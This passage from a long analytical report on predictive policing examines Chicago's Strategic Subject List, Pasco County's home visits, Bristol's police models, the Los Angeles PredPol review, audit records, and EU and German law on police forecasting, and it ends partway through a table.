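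Everyone on probation already has a conviction, and probation officers have a legal duty to supervise them. Police who score the general population, by contrast, may score people who have never been convicted of anything, which is one reason EU law restricts forecasts based on profiling individuals.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013, Chicago's police put 426 people on the first version of their Strategic Subject List. The model behind it, developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology, estimated who was likely to be murdered. It used only two facts about a person, both drawn from arrest records:

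- **First-degree links** were people whom police had arrested together with this person and who later became homicide victims.
- **Second-degree links** were one step further away. Police had arrested this person with someone whom they had also arrested with a later homicide victim.

The model counted links from the past five years, gave recent ones more weight, and raised its risk estimate ever more steeply as links increased. For some people it estimated a risk thousands of times that of the general public. The developers considered such numbers unreliable and capped them at "500+". Police were supposed to list everyone at the cap and the twenty highest-scoring people in each district, but they adjusted the list using police intelligence.

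Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old from Chicago's West Side, learned in the summer of 2013 that he was on the list. A police commander came to his home and warned him about the consequences of further crime. According to the Chicago Tribune, McDaniel had several arrests for minor offences but only one conviction, for a misdemeanour. The Verge reported in 2021 that officers had told him he was likely to be involved in a shooting, but they did not know whether he would be the shooter or the victim. People in the neighbourhood saw the police visits and suspected him of being an informant. Gunmen later shot him on two occasions, and he blamed the list. His account cannot prove that the visits led to the shootings, but it shows how a warning meant to protect someone could endanger them.

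The department gave its commanders little guidance on what to do with the names. Saunders and colleagues, who evaluated the pilot for RAND, interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. Most districts told officers to contact the people on the list, at home or when they happened to see them. At the meetings where commanders reported on their work, two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. Only one district formally offered help, through visits with a charity that worked with former offenders.

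Saunders and colleagues measured the effect by comparing people on the list with others who had similar scores and arrest histories but whom the police had left off. Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely to be shot or murdered, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. City-wide homicides fell by about four a month after the pilot began, but they had already been falling, and the list did not speed up the decline.

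The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, they used a forecast of who might be killed as a list of possible killers. This could also have created a feedback loop for individuals, because later versions of the model counted arrests for violence. Police might arrest someone partly because of a high score, and the arrest could then raise that score further.

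The list also missed nearly all the people it was meant to protect. Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list was introduced, and only about 1% of the victims were on it, so at most six of the 426 people listed were murdered.

By the time RAND published its evaluation in 2016, Chicago police had moved on to a fifth version of their risk model, which used, among other things, the number of times someone had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, their age at latest arrest, and whether police considered them a gang member. Younger people got higher scores. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) covers this version and its successor, which dropped drug arrests and gang membership.

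By July 2018 the police had scored 399,412 people, everyone they had arrested in a four-year period, even for a minor non-violent offence. The system was intended partly to find people at risk of being shot, but a person who had been shot and never arrested got no score, because the department had no identification number for victims.

The scores counted arrests even when prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. Police used the scores to help choose people for "custom notifications", which combined an offer of social services with a warning. People who received one could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The inspector general concluded that the programme may in effect have punished people for crimes they had not been convicted of.

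Other problems came from careless management. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept an old score. All sworn officers could see the scores, and many misunderstood them. One district commander thought that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but police had confirmed gang membership for 16%. Officials also told the inspector general that no outside agency had access, although the county sheriff had been entitled to the scores since 2015. The department ended the programme in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it.

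### Pasco County's home visits

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, gave its deputies much clearer instructions than Chicago's police did. The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* described the programme in 2020. Every three months a computer scored people on their criminal records, and analysts then picked about 100 "prolific offenders" from the results by hand. People gained points for each arrest, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. Their scores rose further if they appeared in five or more police reports, even if only as a witness or victim.

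Deputies then visited these people at home repeatedly. In five years they made more than 12,500 checks on listed people and on others whom analysts and commanders had picked without published criteria. The programme targeted almost 1,000 people, and at least one in ten was under 18. Deputies went to one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in about four months. His only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend almost a year before he became a target, and a juvenile probation officer was already supervising him.

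If families would not cooperate, deputies looked for other offences. They wrote tickets for long grass and missing house numbers, and they fined one teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens. A former deputy summed up the instructions as "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". Most of the 21 families the newspaper interviewed found the visits unhelpful or unbearable. A few parents said they had no complaints, and two of them welcomed the deputies' help with a difficult teenager.

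The sheriff's office defended the programme as an objective method that reduced bias, and credited it with a fall in property crime. The Tampa Bay Times found a similar fall in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. In its reply, which the newspaper published as *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*, the sheriff's office argued that neighbouring forces used the same philosophy, so the regional fall suggested that it worked. But if all the forces used similar methods, comparing them cannot show whether those methods reduced crime, and a comparison with places that did not use them would be a better test.

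Residents sued with the help of the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm. The sheriff's office told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024), and it settled the case in December 2024, just before trial. Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, the law firm's own account, lists three constitutional violations that the office admitted:

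- Deputies may knock on a door as any visitor may, but the checks went well beyond that and violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches.
- The checks interfered with the residents' family relationships, which the First Amendment protects.
- They restricted the residents' liberty without due process, contrary to the Fourteenth Amendment.

The office also promised never to revive the programme, and a federal court can enforce the agreement. The residents received $105,000. 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case* reports that the money would come from a risk fund run by the Florida sheriffs' association. None of the three violations depended on whether the scores were accurate, so the visits would have been unlawful even if everyone on the list had later committed a crime.

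### Border Patrol and drivers' finances

People in Pasco knew that deputies were watching them, but the US Border Patrol analyses drivers' finances for local police in secret. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, published in September 2026, identifies the units that do this as Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* summarises how one team's work led to a stop in Montana in May 2026. A Border Patrol analyst saw what he considered signs of drug dealing in a driver's financial activity, looked up the man's criminal history, and sent the information to a highway patrol sergeant. The sergeant stopped the car, giving an obstructed number plate as the reason. Officers tested the driver's blood and charged him with driving under the influence, and he later faced a charge of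 possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

Critics use the term *parallel construction* for cases in which police create a second, ordinary explanation for an investigation that began with information they want to keep secret. The practice makes a forecast very hard to challenge. A driver stopped for an obstructed number plate can dispute the obstruction, but has no way to dispute the analysis of bank records that prompted the stop without knowing that it exists.

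404 Media found teams in two of Border Patrol's twenty sectors, one on the Canadian border and one on the Mexican border. Border Patrol's parent agency would not say whether there were others, which financial activity it monitors, or whether it gets warrants for the records. In *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* (October 2026), EPIC urged lawmakers to restrict federal agencies' use of predictive policing and financial data.

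It is unclear whether the teams use a statistical model. In the Montana case, an analyst may have looked through databases and made a judgement. Finding marijuana in one car does not show that the method works either. To calculate its precision, researchers would need to know how many drivers police stopped on the teams' advice without finding anything. Those drivers are unlikely to appear in court records, and they may never learn why police stopped them.

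Border Patrol has been similarly careful to hide its use of number-plate readers, which flag drivers with supposedly suspicious routes. In PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, former officials said the agency had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about the readers.

### Using scores to offer help

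The best argument for scoring people is that it can find those who are likely to be shot while there is still time to help them. Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?* quotes Miles Wernick, who led the work on Chicago's model, comparing this scoring to identifying smoking as a risk factor for lung cancer. Not every smoker gets cancer, but smoking greatly increases the risk. The comparison is statistically fair, but advising a smoker to quit does little harm if that smoker would have stayed healthy anyway, whereas a police warning based on a mistaken forecast can do a great deal.

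Chicago's records contain useful information about who is in danger. A 2017 analysis of the city's Strategic Subject List, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that being the victim of a shooting or an assault predicted future involvement in gun violence far better than an arrest for domestic violence or weapon possession did.

Later research made stronger predictions. In 2022 the economist Sara Heller and three colleagues published *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*. They trained a model on Chicago police records of almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot, about 130 times the rate for the average resident.

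The choice of what to predict matters because police learn of most shooting injuries wherever they happen, while arrests depend heavily on where officers are and whom they suspect. Heller and colleagues found that their model did not, on average, overestimate the risk to Black men, even though biased policing may have affected the arrest records it used. Like the city's list, however, it could make predictions only for people already in police records.

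A precision of 13% is almost the same as the 12% in the invented example, where police would wrongly suspect 495 people. Heller and colleagues considered it good enough to justify spending up to $123,500 per person on social services, if the services halved the risk of being shot. They saw legal, ethical and practical barriers to using the same predictions for law enforcement.

A Chicago programme called READI tested this kind of help in a randomized trial of 2,456 men. READI offered an 18-month job, cognitive behavioural therapy and other support. An algorithm chose some of the men, and outreach workers and justice system staff referred others. Heller and other researchers reported in 2024 that, after 20 months, the programme had not significantly reduced the study's main measure of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides were 65% lower, but that difference could have been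 due to chance.

The results were much better for men referred by outreach workers. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and they were victims 43% less often, with the largest reductions among those the model also rated high risk. A score may therefore work best alongside the judgment of someone who knows the people concerned. The results are weaker evidence for choosing people by algorithm alone.

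Whether a forecast harms the person it names depends mostly on how people act on it. In the invented example, 495 of the 565 people flagged were never going to commit the crime. Weekly police visits to everyone flagged would harm those 495 people, but they could decline a job offer from an outreach worker.

How much good the help can do still depends on how good the score is. If a job programme halved the risk of offending, giving places to all 565 people would prevent 35 offences, or one for every 16 places. If only ten people in the population were going to offend, the programme would need about 145 places to prevent one offence. A city with a limited budget might then do better to skip the scoring and open the programme to everyone in the worst-affected neighbourhoods.

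Help and enforcement are also hard to keep apart once police hold the list. Chicago offered services along with a threat of harsher charges. A spokeswoman for the Pasco sheriff's office, responding to a lawsuit in 2022, described the programme to a Florida news outlet as an attempt to connect past offenders with "resources to break the cycle of recidivism", according to Reason. A city that wants to use scores only for help could give them to a health department or a charity and bar police from seeing them, so that a person's score could not later appear in an arrest report.

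## Who can be held to account for a forecast

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Families in Pasco County eventually held their sheriff to account because deputies had come to their doors and the families could sue. A man stopped by police in an area where a model forecasts crime is in a weaker position. The officer can explain the stop, but perhaps not why a patrol car was on that street, and whoever could explain that may work for a software company in another state.

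Bennett Moses and Chan argue that predictive software can make it harder for officers and their agencies to account for their decisions. An oversight board can ask a commander who picks streets from experience for the reasons, good or bad, but when software makes the choice, several people each know part of the reason and nobody may know all of it.

### From a crime report to a stop

Suppose an officer stops a man in a box marked on the forecast map, finds nothing and lets him go. The man complains that police are always on his street. At least five people had a part in sending them there.

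| Person | What they can explain | What they can blame on others |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever recorded the earlier crimes | Why an incident went into the database as a burglary | What the department later did with the record |
| Vendor | How the formula turns records into a ranking | Bad data, and the department's choice of crimes to forecast |
| Analyst | Which crimes and settings the department chose | The vendor's secret formula, and errors in the records |
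| Commander | Why the department uses forecasts, and what orders officers have | The ranking, and how officers behave in the box |
| Officer | Why he stopped this man | The map |

Every excuse in the last column could be true, and the man would still not know whether the box belonged on the map.

PredPol and one of its clients gave conflicting accounts of whether the company had advised against forecasting drug crime. Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, told The Markup that it advised departments not to forecast drug offences but left the decision to them. Four departments forecast them anyway between 2018 and 2021, including the one in Piscataway, New Jersey. Its chief, Thomas Mosier, did not recall receiving any instructions about which crimes to avoid. A dated copy of the advice would have shown whether the company or the department was at fault.

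The commander is the best person to hold responsible, because only the commander can refuse the software, change the orders and discipline officers. But a commander needs information from the other four to answer for a forecast. Liberty's proposal that a named person should answer for every AI-assisted decision would therefore achieve little unless that person could demand the vendor's formula and the analyst's settings.

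### Avon and Somerset's 23 models

Sarre and Livings (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Administration of Criminal Justice*, note that Bennett Moses and Chan drew mainly on American practice. American departments often buy software from companies that keep their formulas secret. The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence and policing* suggests that police can ease this problem by owning their systems and designing them in house, as Avon and Somerset Police did in south-west England.

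Liberty Investigates and WIRED reported the results in 2026, using hundreds of pages of documents obtained through public records requests. Liberty, the parent organisation of Liberty Investigates, supports a resident's legal case against the force, so it has an interest in the outcome. However, much of the most damaging evidence comes from council staff, reviewers the councils hired, and the police.

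The force built at least 23 models to predict, among other things, who would commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. Some models used the Think Family Database, which the force and Bristol City Council launched in 2016. It has records on nearly half a million residents, including police intelligence and data on mental health and free school meals. The council relied on laws that let agencies share data to meet duties such as protecting children, and did not ask residents for consent. It later offered them an opt-out in its tax letters.

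Two of the models scored children on their risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent who ran the joint data team for the council, says most of the children with the highest scores were already known to social workers. The police then decided to score children across all five council areas in the region. Talks on sharing data with the other councils stalled, so the police used only their own records, without the social data that the models had relied on.

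Council staff soon noticed that the results had worsened. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. Staff described the models as "not fit for operational use", and by June 2023 the council had stopped using them.

That year Social Finance, a nonprofit, reviewed the project for Bristol and a neighbouring council. It found the database useful to child protection staff but called the risk scores the weakest part of the project. The reviewers wanted to test the models but could not, because nobody could find the source code or the variables. Replies to records requests suggest that neither the police nor the council kept a record of the decision to stop using the two models.

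The models were designed in-house, so no vendor could withhold them as a trade secret, but the reviewers still could not examine them. Elle Pearson, a doctoral researcher who interviewed more than a dozen police and council staff, said that when she started, nobody could tell her what data they had or which system used it. In some cases, she said, a single person might be building models that affected hundreds of thousands of people.

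In March 2016 the force's ethics committee advised it to guard against bias and to tell the public how and why it was using predictions. The committee does not appear to have discussed predictions after 2017. The force's website says that a dedicated ethics group reviews each data science project, but a spokesperson told WIRED that the group had never met, because no model had raised potential ethical issues. If the group meets only after someone else has found a problem, the people who build the models can decide whether the group reviews their work.

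The force released performance data on 13 models from 2017 to 2024. Eticas, an AI auditing firm that examined the data for WIRED, concluded that most had low precision. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten people the burglary model flagged went on to offend. The force replied that it had never deployed this model, and that an automated process had kept scoring it from an old file that nobody deleted.

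If that is right, the bad predictions harmed nobody. The spokesperson said that a police expert reviews each model before use, and that the force updates or switches off models with problems. Outsiders would need a dated list of the models in use to check this.

A model still in use, in the force's Offender Management App, has much higher precision. In data the force released in July 2025, about three in four people the model flagged did offend, although it missed two-thirds of those who offended.

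John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, first heard of the app in 2023, years after the force created it. He had been convicted of assault for striking an officer at a 2017 protest, though the officer conceded that it appeared to be an accident. In early 2024 he asked the police how they were using his data, and they refused to say. They did not confirm that he was on the app until months later, after he had hired solicitors.

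In 2025 the police told Pegram that he had no risk score, because they had not linked him to an offence in the past two years. He still doesn't know what else the app holds about him or how it might affect the way officers treat him. That July, his lawyers notified the force that he intended to bring a legal challenge. The force would not comment on his case, but said it was looking for an independent party to review its models. The app was designed to cover about 300,000 people, few of whom could pay solicitors to find out whether they had a score.

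Davies, an official who has since retired, says the scores had minimal effect because his staff did not understand, value or rely on them. He believes the database helped protect children, and that the team acted for the right reasons but lacked the capacity to do the work properly.

Staff comments to Social Finance partly support Davies's defence that nobody used the results. One staff member said they would not cite the database in a meeting because they lacked confidence in its accuracy. But another described working through a list of 30 names, emailing people and checking details, before giving up because it took too long, so at least one official acted on the scores. Without the code or better records, nobody can establish which children officials looked into or which ones the models missed. If Davies were right, it would also be unclear why the police and the council scored thousands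 of people.

In 2019 Andy Marsh, then the force's chief constable, announced that predictive analytics would drive every part of the force within 12 months. He now heads the College of Policing, which hosts the new national centre for AI in policing. He says the college will test tools rigorously before spreading them, but he has a personal stake in how well his old force's tools perform, which is a good reason for someone outside the college to judge them. Campaigners are still asking what the force uses. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance Bristol Townhall* advertised a public meeting on the force's current crime-predicting tools for 1 October 2026.

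### The Los Angeles review

In August 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the city's police, told its inspector general to examine the department's data-driven programmes. The Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) shows that even an investigator with access to the databases could establish little.

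The department measured the time officers spent in PredPol's boxes in two ways. Its main dashboard relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and close it when they left, while PredPol's system used location devices in the cars. For 2018, the dashboard showed 3,877 hours in the Devonshire division and PredPol's system showed 901. In the Harbor division, the dashboard showed 9 hours and PredPol's system showed 373.

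According to the dashboard, patrol time in the boxes rose by 41% across the city in 2018, while vehicle crime fell by 3%. The inspector general did not conclude that this was a success, though a department could easily have presented it as one, because the two systems disagreed and other factors might have reduced crime.

The location data for January 2019 show 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, so officers may often have just been driving through. The most-visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. The data also show five visits of more than ten hours, but according to the officers' own logs, they were answering calls or working elsewhere in the area at the time.

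The inspector general thought such short visits probably had little effect on residents. They also seem unlikely to have deterred much crime in the boxes. Supporters who credit the forecasts with reducing crime and critics who blame them for heavy policing would both have to explain how mostly brief visits could have had that effect.

Operation LASER, the department's other main programme, gave individuals points for factors such as gang membership, violent crime arrests and police contacts, and marked zones for extra patrols. Its records had similar faults. Divisions differed in how they chose people and documented the choice. The department had no policy on keeping the bulletins it issued about these people, so many were missing when the inspector general asked for them. In the patrol zones, up to about a third of the police time recorded in 2018 came from cars parked at police buildings.

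The department had used PredPol since 2011 but did not appear to compile regular reports on it. The inspector general recommended that the department reconcile the two sets of patrol data, publish basic figures regularly, seek independent evaluations and consider consulting residents before adopting new programmes.

A memo dated 15 April 2020 announced that the Los Angeles Police Department would stop using PredPol immediately. BuzzFeed News reported that Chief Michel Moore blamed the city's financial crisis and the pandemic. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes him on projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", although a year earlier the company had been providing the software free. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition said that community organising had forced the decision. Both explanations could be partly true.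 Because the official reason was money, the department did not have to say whether the programme had worked.

### What defendants and the public learn

The Markup asked police departments that had made arrests at the time and place of a forecast whether officers were there because of the software. They generally would not comment. The few departments that discussed whether forecasts had led to stops, arrests or use of force either could not recall or said that no arrests had resulted.

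In February 2019 a Los Angeles officer stopped Corey Moses for smoking in a no-smoking area near a train station, at a time when a model had forecast crime there. The officer found a warrant for an unpaid fare-evasion fine, and Moses spent the night in jail. The department did not respond when The Markup asked whether the officer had been following a forecast. Asked a similar question about an arrest at a housing complex, the deputy chief in Elgin, Illinois, said that the forecast had not led to the arrest and that police spent time there because of other programmes. A defendant could not check such an explanation without a record of why officers were there.

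The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Markup that its members are not informed when forecasting software leads to charges. Jumana Musa, who directs the association's work on searches and surveillance, called the lack of information a "fundamental hurdle" to a fair defence. Prosecutors may be equally unaware. When their national association asked a small number of its members, none had heard of the software being part of a case. An officer can truthfully report seeing a man smoke without mentioning the map that led to the patrol, so the software's role can go unreported without anyone concealing it.

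Knowing about the forecast would not always help the defendant. Moses was smoking where he should not have been, regardless of why the officer was there. Knowing about the forecast would matter more if an officer had treated a nervous glance as suspicious because it happened inside a box, or if a lawyer wanted to show that police enforced smoking rules only in certain neighbourhoods.

Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that courts too often deny defendants the source code of software that produces evidence for a trial. *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, by Purves, Davis and Gilbert, describes how Eric Loomis could not examine the proprietary risk score that a Wisconsin court had considered, while a New Jersey court later let a defendant inspect the DNA software used against him. Both men knew that the software existed, but a defendant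 who has never heard of a patrol forecast cannot ask to see it.

The public often knows just as little. Advocates in at least six cities told The Markup they had not known their police used PredPol. One was a pastor in Haverhill, Massachusetts, who had chaired a citywide task force on diversity. The sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, would not confirm that it used the software, citing public and officer safety. Its lawyer said that, hypothetically, criminals might otherwise outwit the system. That is a reasonable argument for keeping current forecasts secret, but it does not justify hiding old ones or the existence of a contract.

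Lungu writes in *Predictive policing AI is on the rise* that most American police departments have no clear policy on algorithmic decisions and disclose little or nothing about how they develop or check their models. She points to San Jose, California, as a better example. City departments there must assess an AI system's risks before using it, and the city's principles require its AI tools to be transparent to the public.

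### When a human makes the final decision

Police often answer criticism by pointing out that a person, not the software, makes the final decision. Bristol City Council says that analytics never replaced professional judgement. Queensland's police have tried software that flags high-risk domestic violence offenders, and humans decide whether the risk justifies a home visit.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. He concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect. Requiring a human decision can then make things worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame to the frontline worker who uses it.

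Patrol officers are especially badly placed to check a forecast. The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent time with Los Angeles officers who used such software, and Purves and colleagues report that most of them admitted they did not understand how or why it worked. An officer can ignore a box, but has little basis for judging that it should rank fortieth instead of fourth. Officers also have a reason to comply, because they may have to explain themselves if a burglary happens in a box they skipped, but are unlikely to be asked about an uneventful visit.

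The Bristol case is evidence that human checking sometimes works. Staff there knew many of the children and could compare the scores with their own knowledge. They noticed that the exploitation models were failing, and the council stopped using them. Even so, the employee with the list of 30 names stopped checking them because they didn't have time. Davies himself warns that staff may "see the computer say something" and stop using their own judgement.

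Green would make the agency responsible instead of the operator. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and win public approval before using it. Approval at the start would not have been enough in Bristol, where the models got worse after the police changed the data, so the agency would need fresh approval whenever it made a major change.

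### When the vendor leaves out race

PredPol's formula used only the type, place and time of past crimes. The Pasco County sheriff's office similarly defended its scores for named people, claiming that leaving out descriptive features such as race removed "any opportunity for bias". Leaving out race does mean that PredPol's formula will give two streets with identical crime records the same score, whoever lives there.

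A model that leaves out race can still distribute patrols unevenly between racial groups. In Northridge, a mostly White part of Los Angeles, The Markup found that forecasts clustered on blocks where almost all the residents were Latino. Elgin's deputy chief called the pattern in his own city "bias-by-proxy". A department might be able to justify such a pattern by showing that those blocks had more crime, but it would need data on race to notice the pattern, and it can use that data in an audit without adding it to the model.

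The results of an audit also have to reach the people who will answer for them. PredPol did not give its police clients the founders' 2018 study of how unequally the formula would have distributed patrols in Indianapolis. MacDonald said this was because the study was independent academic work. Police chiefs could therefore repeat in good faith that the software ignored race, without knowing what its inventors had found.

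Avon and Somerset checked for racial differences using an app that compared the average risk scores of White people and people of colour. It found no significant difference. Eticas said this did not test whether a model's results were discriminatory, and a simple example shows why. Suppose two groups of 100 people have these scores, and police visit anyone who scores 80 or more.

| | Scores | Average | People visited |
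|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | All 100 people score 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Group B | 20 people score 90 and 80 score 15 | 30 | 20 |

The averages are identical, but police visit only people in group B. A proper test would compare how many people police visit in each group and how many of those visits are mistakes.

### The records an audit needs

Supporters of forecasting reply that police discretion is even harder to examine than an algorithm. Purves and colleagues quote the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors, who write that an algorithm's opacity "does not prevent us from scrutinizing its construction or experimenting with its behavior".

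The box in the earlier example of the self-exciting model shows what such an experiment could reveal. Its predicted rate was 0.056 burglaries a day, of which 0.011 came from a burglary ten days earlier. Suppose a patrol had discovered that burglary, and the map showed only boxes with a rate of at least 0.05. If an auditor removed the burglary from the data and ran the formula again with the other values unchanged, the rate would fall to 0.045 and the box would drop off the map. The auditor could then tell residents that an earlier patrol had helped cause the next one.

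This works only if the department has kept the right records.

| Record | What an auditor could find out | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Data version:** a dated copy of the crime data, settings and code behind each forecast | Whether different data would have changed the map | Reviewers in Bristol could not test the models |
| **Boxes issued:** every box that officers received, with its date and shift | Whether a street was on the map when police stopped someone there | Defence lawyers could not tell whether a forecast had played a part |
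| **Time patrolled:** arrivals and departures, including visits that no forecast prompted | Whether officers followed the map and how long they stayed | Los Angeles had two sets of figures that disagreed |
| **Stops and outcomes:** whom officers stopped, why, and what they found | Whether a forecast led to more stops, and of whom | Departments could not or would not say whether forecasts had led to stops |

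Auditors also need to be able to match the records to one another. Plainfield was the only one of 38 agencies to give The Markup more than a few days of data on when officers were in the boxes, and none of those data matched the arrest reports perfectly. If each stop record included the box number and the reason the officer was there, auditors would not have to guess. The department should also record who approved, changed or switched off each model, and why.

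Jabri was able to study boxes that dropped off the map because good records existed, but the public may never see such records. The Markup found the forecasts it studied through a link on the Los Angeles police website, and the linked page is now closed to the public.

Complete records could show why the area around the station was on the map and whether the officer went there because of the map, but not why the officer stopped Moses rather than another smoker. Departments could also keep records of patrols and stops without forecasting software, so the model's only real advantage is that its forecast can be rerun.

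Someone independent then has to examine the records and publish the results. Purves and colleagues describe two audits that companies requested of their own products. ShotSpotter, which makes gunshot detectors, asked New York University's Policing Project to check whether its sensors threatened bystanders' privacy, and adopted nearly all of the recommendations. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of one part of its system, then used the largely positive findings to suggest that the audit had cleared the whole system. A police board that receives a favourable audit should therefore ask who chose what the auditor examined.

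## What the law allows and requires

The law can control what crime police predict, which data they analyse, whom they stop and which forecasting software they buy. The European Union has the clearest rule on what police may predict, German and British law have detailed rules on data analysis, and American courts and cities have done most to settle the rules on stops and software purchases. Few of these rules require anyone to check whether a forecast is right.

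### What police may predict

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned anyone in the EU from selling or using an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about an individual. The Act's examples of traits and characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

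The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Usually this means that police already reasonably suspect the person.

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The table gives some of the guidelines' examples.

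| What the system predicts | What it uses | Status under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Who will commit terrorism or similar crimes | Age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Banned |
| Which children will become violent or steal | The risk scores of their parents, siblings and friends | Probably banned |
| Whether two suspects will carry out an armed robbery | Place forecasts and number-plate data, after police have verified chats about buying guns | Allowed |
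| Where burglary or knife crime is likely | Past crime rates by area and street maps | Outside the ban |
| Whether someone will offend, given a home in a high-crime area | The area's score and other personal data | Banned if the system relies only on profiling |

Because the ban includes the word "solely", a police force could try to escape it by adding one harmless fact to a profile. The European Commission says that any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful", and that each system needs its own assessment. The ban also applies to companies that score people on behalf of the police.

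The American programmes described earlier show that the line would be hard to draw. Pasco County gave people points for arrests. An old arrest is a verifiable fact, but a court would have to decide whether it is directly linked to a burglary that has not happened yet. None of the Commission's examples involves a police force scoring people who are not in custody on their arrest records. Chicago's first list would have fallen outside the ban because it estimated who would be murdered, and Article 5(1)(d) covers only predictions of who will offend.

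A place-based forecast falls outside the ban because it does not assess an individual. However, the Commission treats a system as person-based if it uses an area's score as part of a person's profile. The guidelines do not discuss the reverse case, in which known offenders' records raise the score of the street where they live. Britain's planned crime map may work that way, although the Act does not apply to British police. In the EU, a developer could argue that such a system still predicts places, while a resident could answer that it has profiled the people who live there.

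**High-risk systems.** Person-based systems that the Act doesn't ban usually fall into its high-risk category, which Annex III defines by use. The category includes police tools that assess the risk of someone offending or becoming a victim. Developers have to manage a system's risks, check its training data, document how it works and build it to keep logs. Police have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, keep the logs and assign people to oversee it. Those people need the training to interpret its results and the authority to stop using it.

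Green's research, discussed in the previous section, gives reason to doubt that such oversight will catch many errors. The Commission expects reviewers to do more than sign off on results. It cites a 2022 ruling on airline passenger data in which the Court of Justice required people to check every automated match for false alarms and discrimination, using objective criteria.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include police risk assessment. Police will register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see, so residents may still not learn that a system exists.

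Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list place-based forecasting, so an ordinary map of predicted burglaries is neither banned nor high-risk. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased results will distort the data the system learns from later. This duty does not apply to maps used to direct patrols, although most research on the problem has studied them.

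National authorities enforce the ban. For police systems, the authority is normally the data protection regulator. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. The authorities have had these powers since 2 August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that none had announced any action over a banned practice.

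The ban also does not require anyone to check whether police records are accurate. The European Commission acknowledges that predictions from historical crime data can reinforce bias. But a system that meets the exception is lawful under Article 5 even if it relies on skewed records, and the ban does not apply to maps that predict where crime will occur.

### Which data police may analyse

German law first addresses how police use data, rather than what they predict from it. A 2018 law in Hesse and a 2019 law in Hamburg allowed police to link separate databases and search them together. Police in Hesse used their platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. It runs on Gotham, a program made by the American company Palantir. Hamburg's police had not yet used their power when the country's highest court ruled on both laws on 16 February 2023.

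The Federal Constitutional Court found both laws unconstitutional. Its official summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), explains that analysing stored data is a separate intrusion from collecting it, because the analysis can reveal things about a person that no single record contains. The two laws set almost no limits on the data or the methods and, as written, would have allowed self-learning software and forecasts of how dangerous particular people were. The police lacked such software at the time, but the court judged the laws by what they permitted.

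Police need a stronger reason for a more serious intrusion. Its seriousness depends on how much data police use, how deeply they analyse it, how often the method makes mistakes, how likely it is to discriminate, and how hard it is to trace the links the software makes.

| Kind of analysis | When police may use it |
|---|---|
| Unlimited data and methods, as in Hesse and Hamburg | To protect especially important interests such as life or liberty, when there is an identifiable danger to them |
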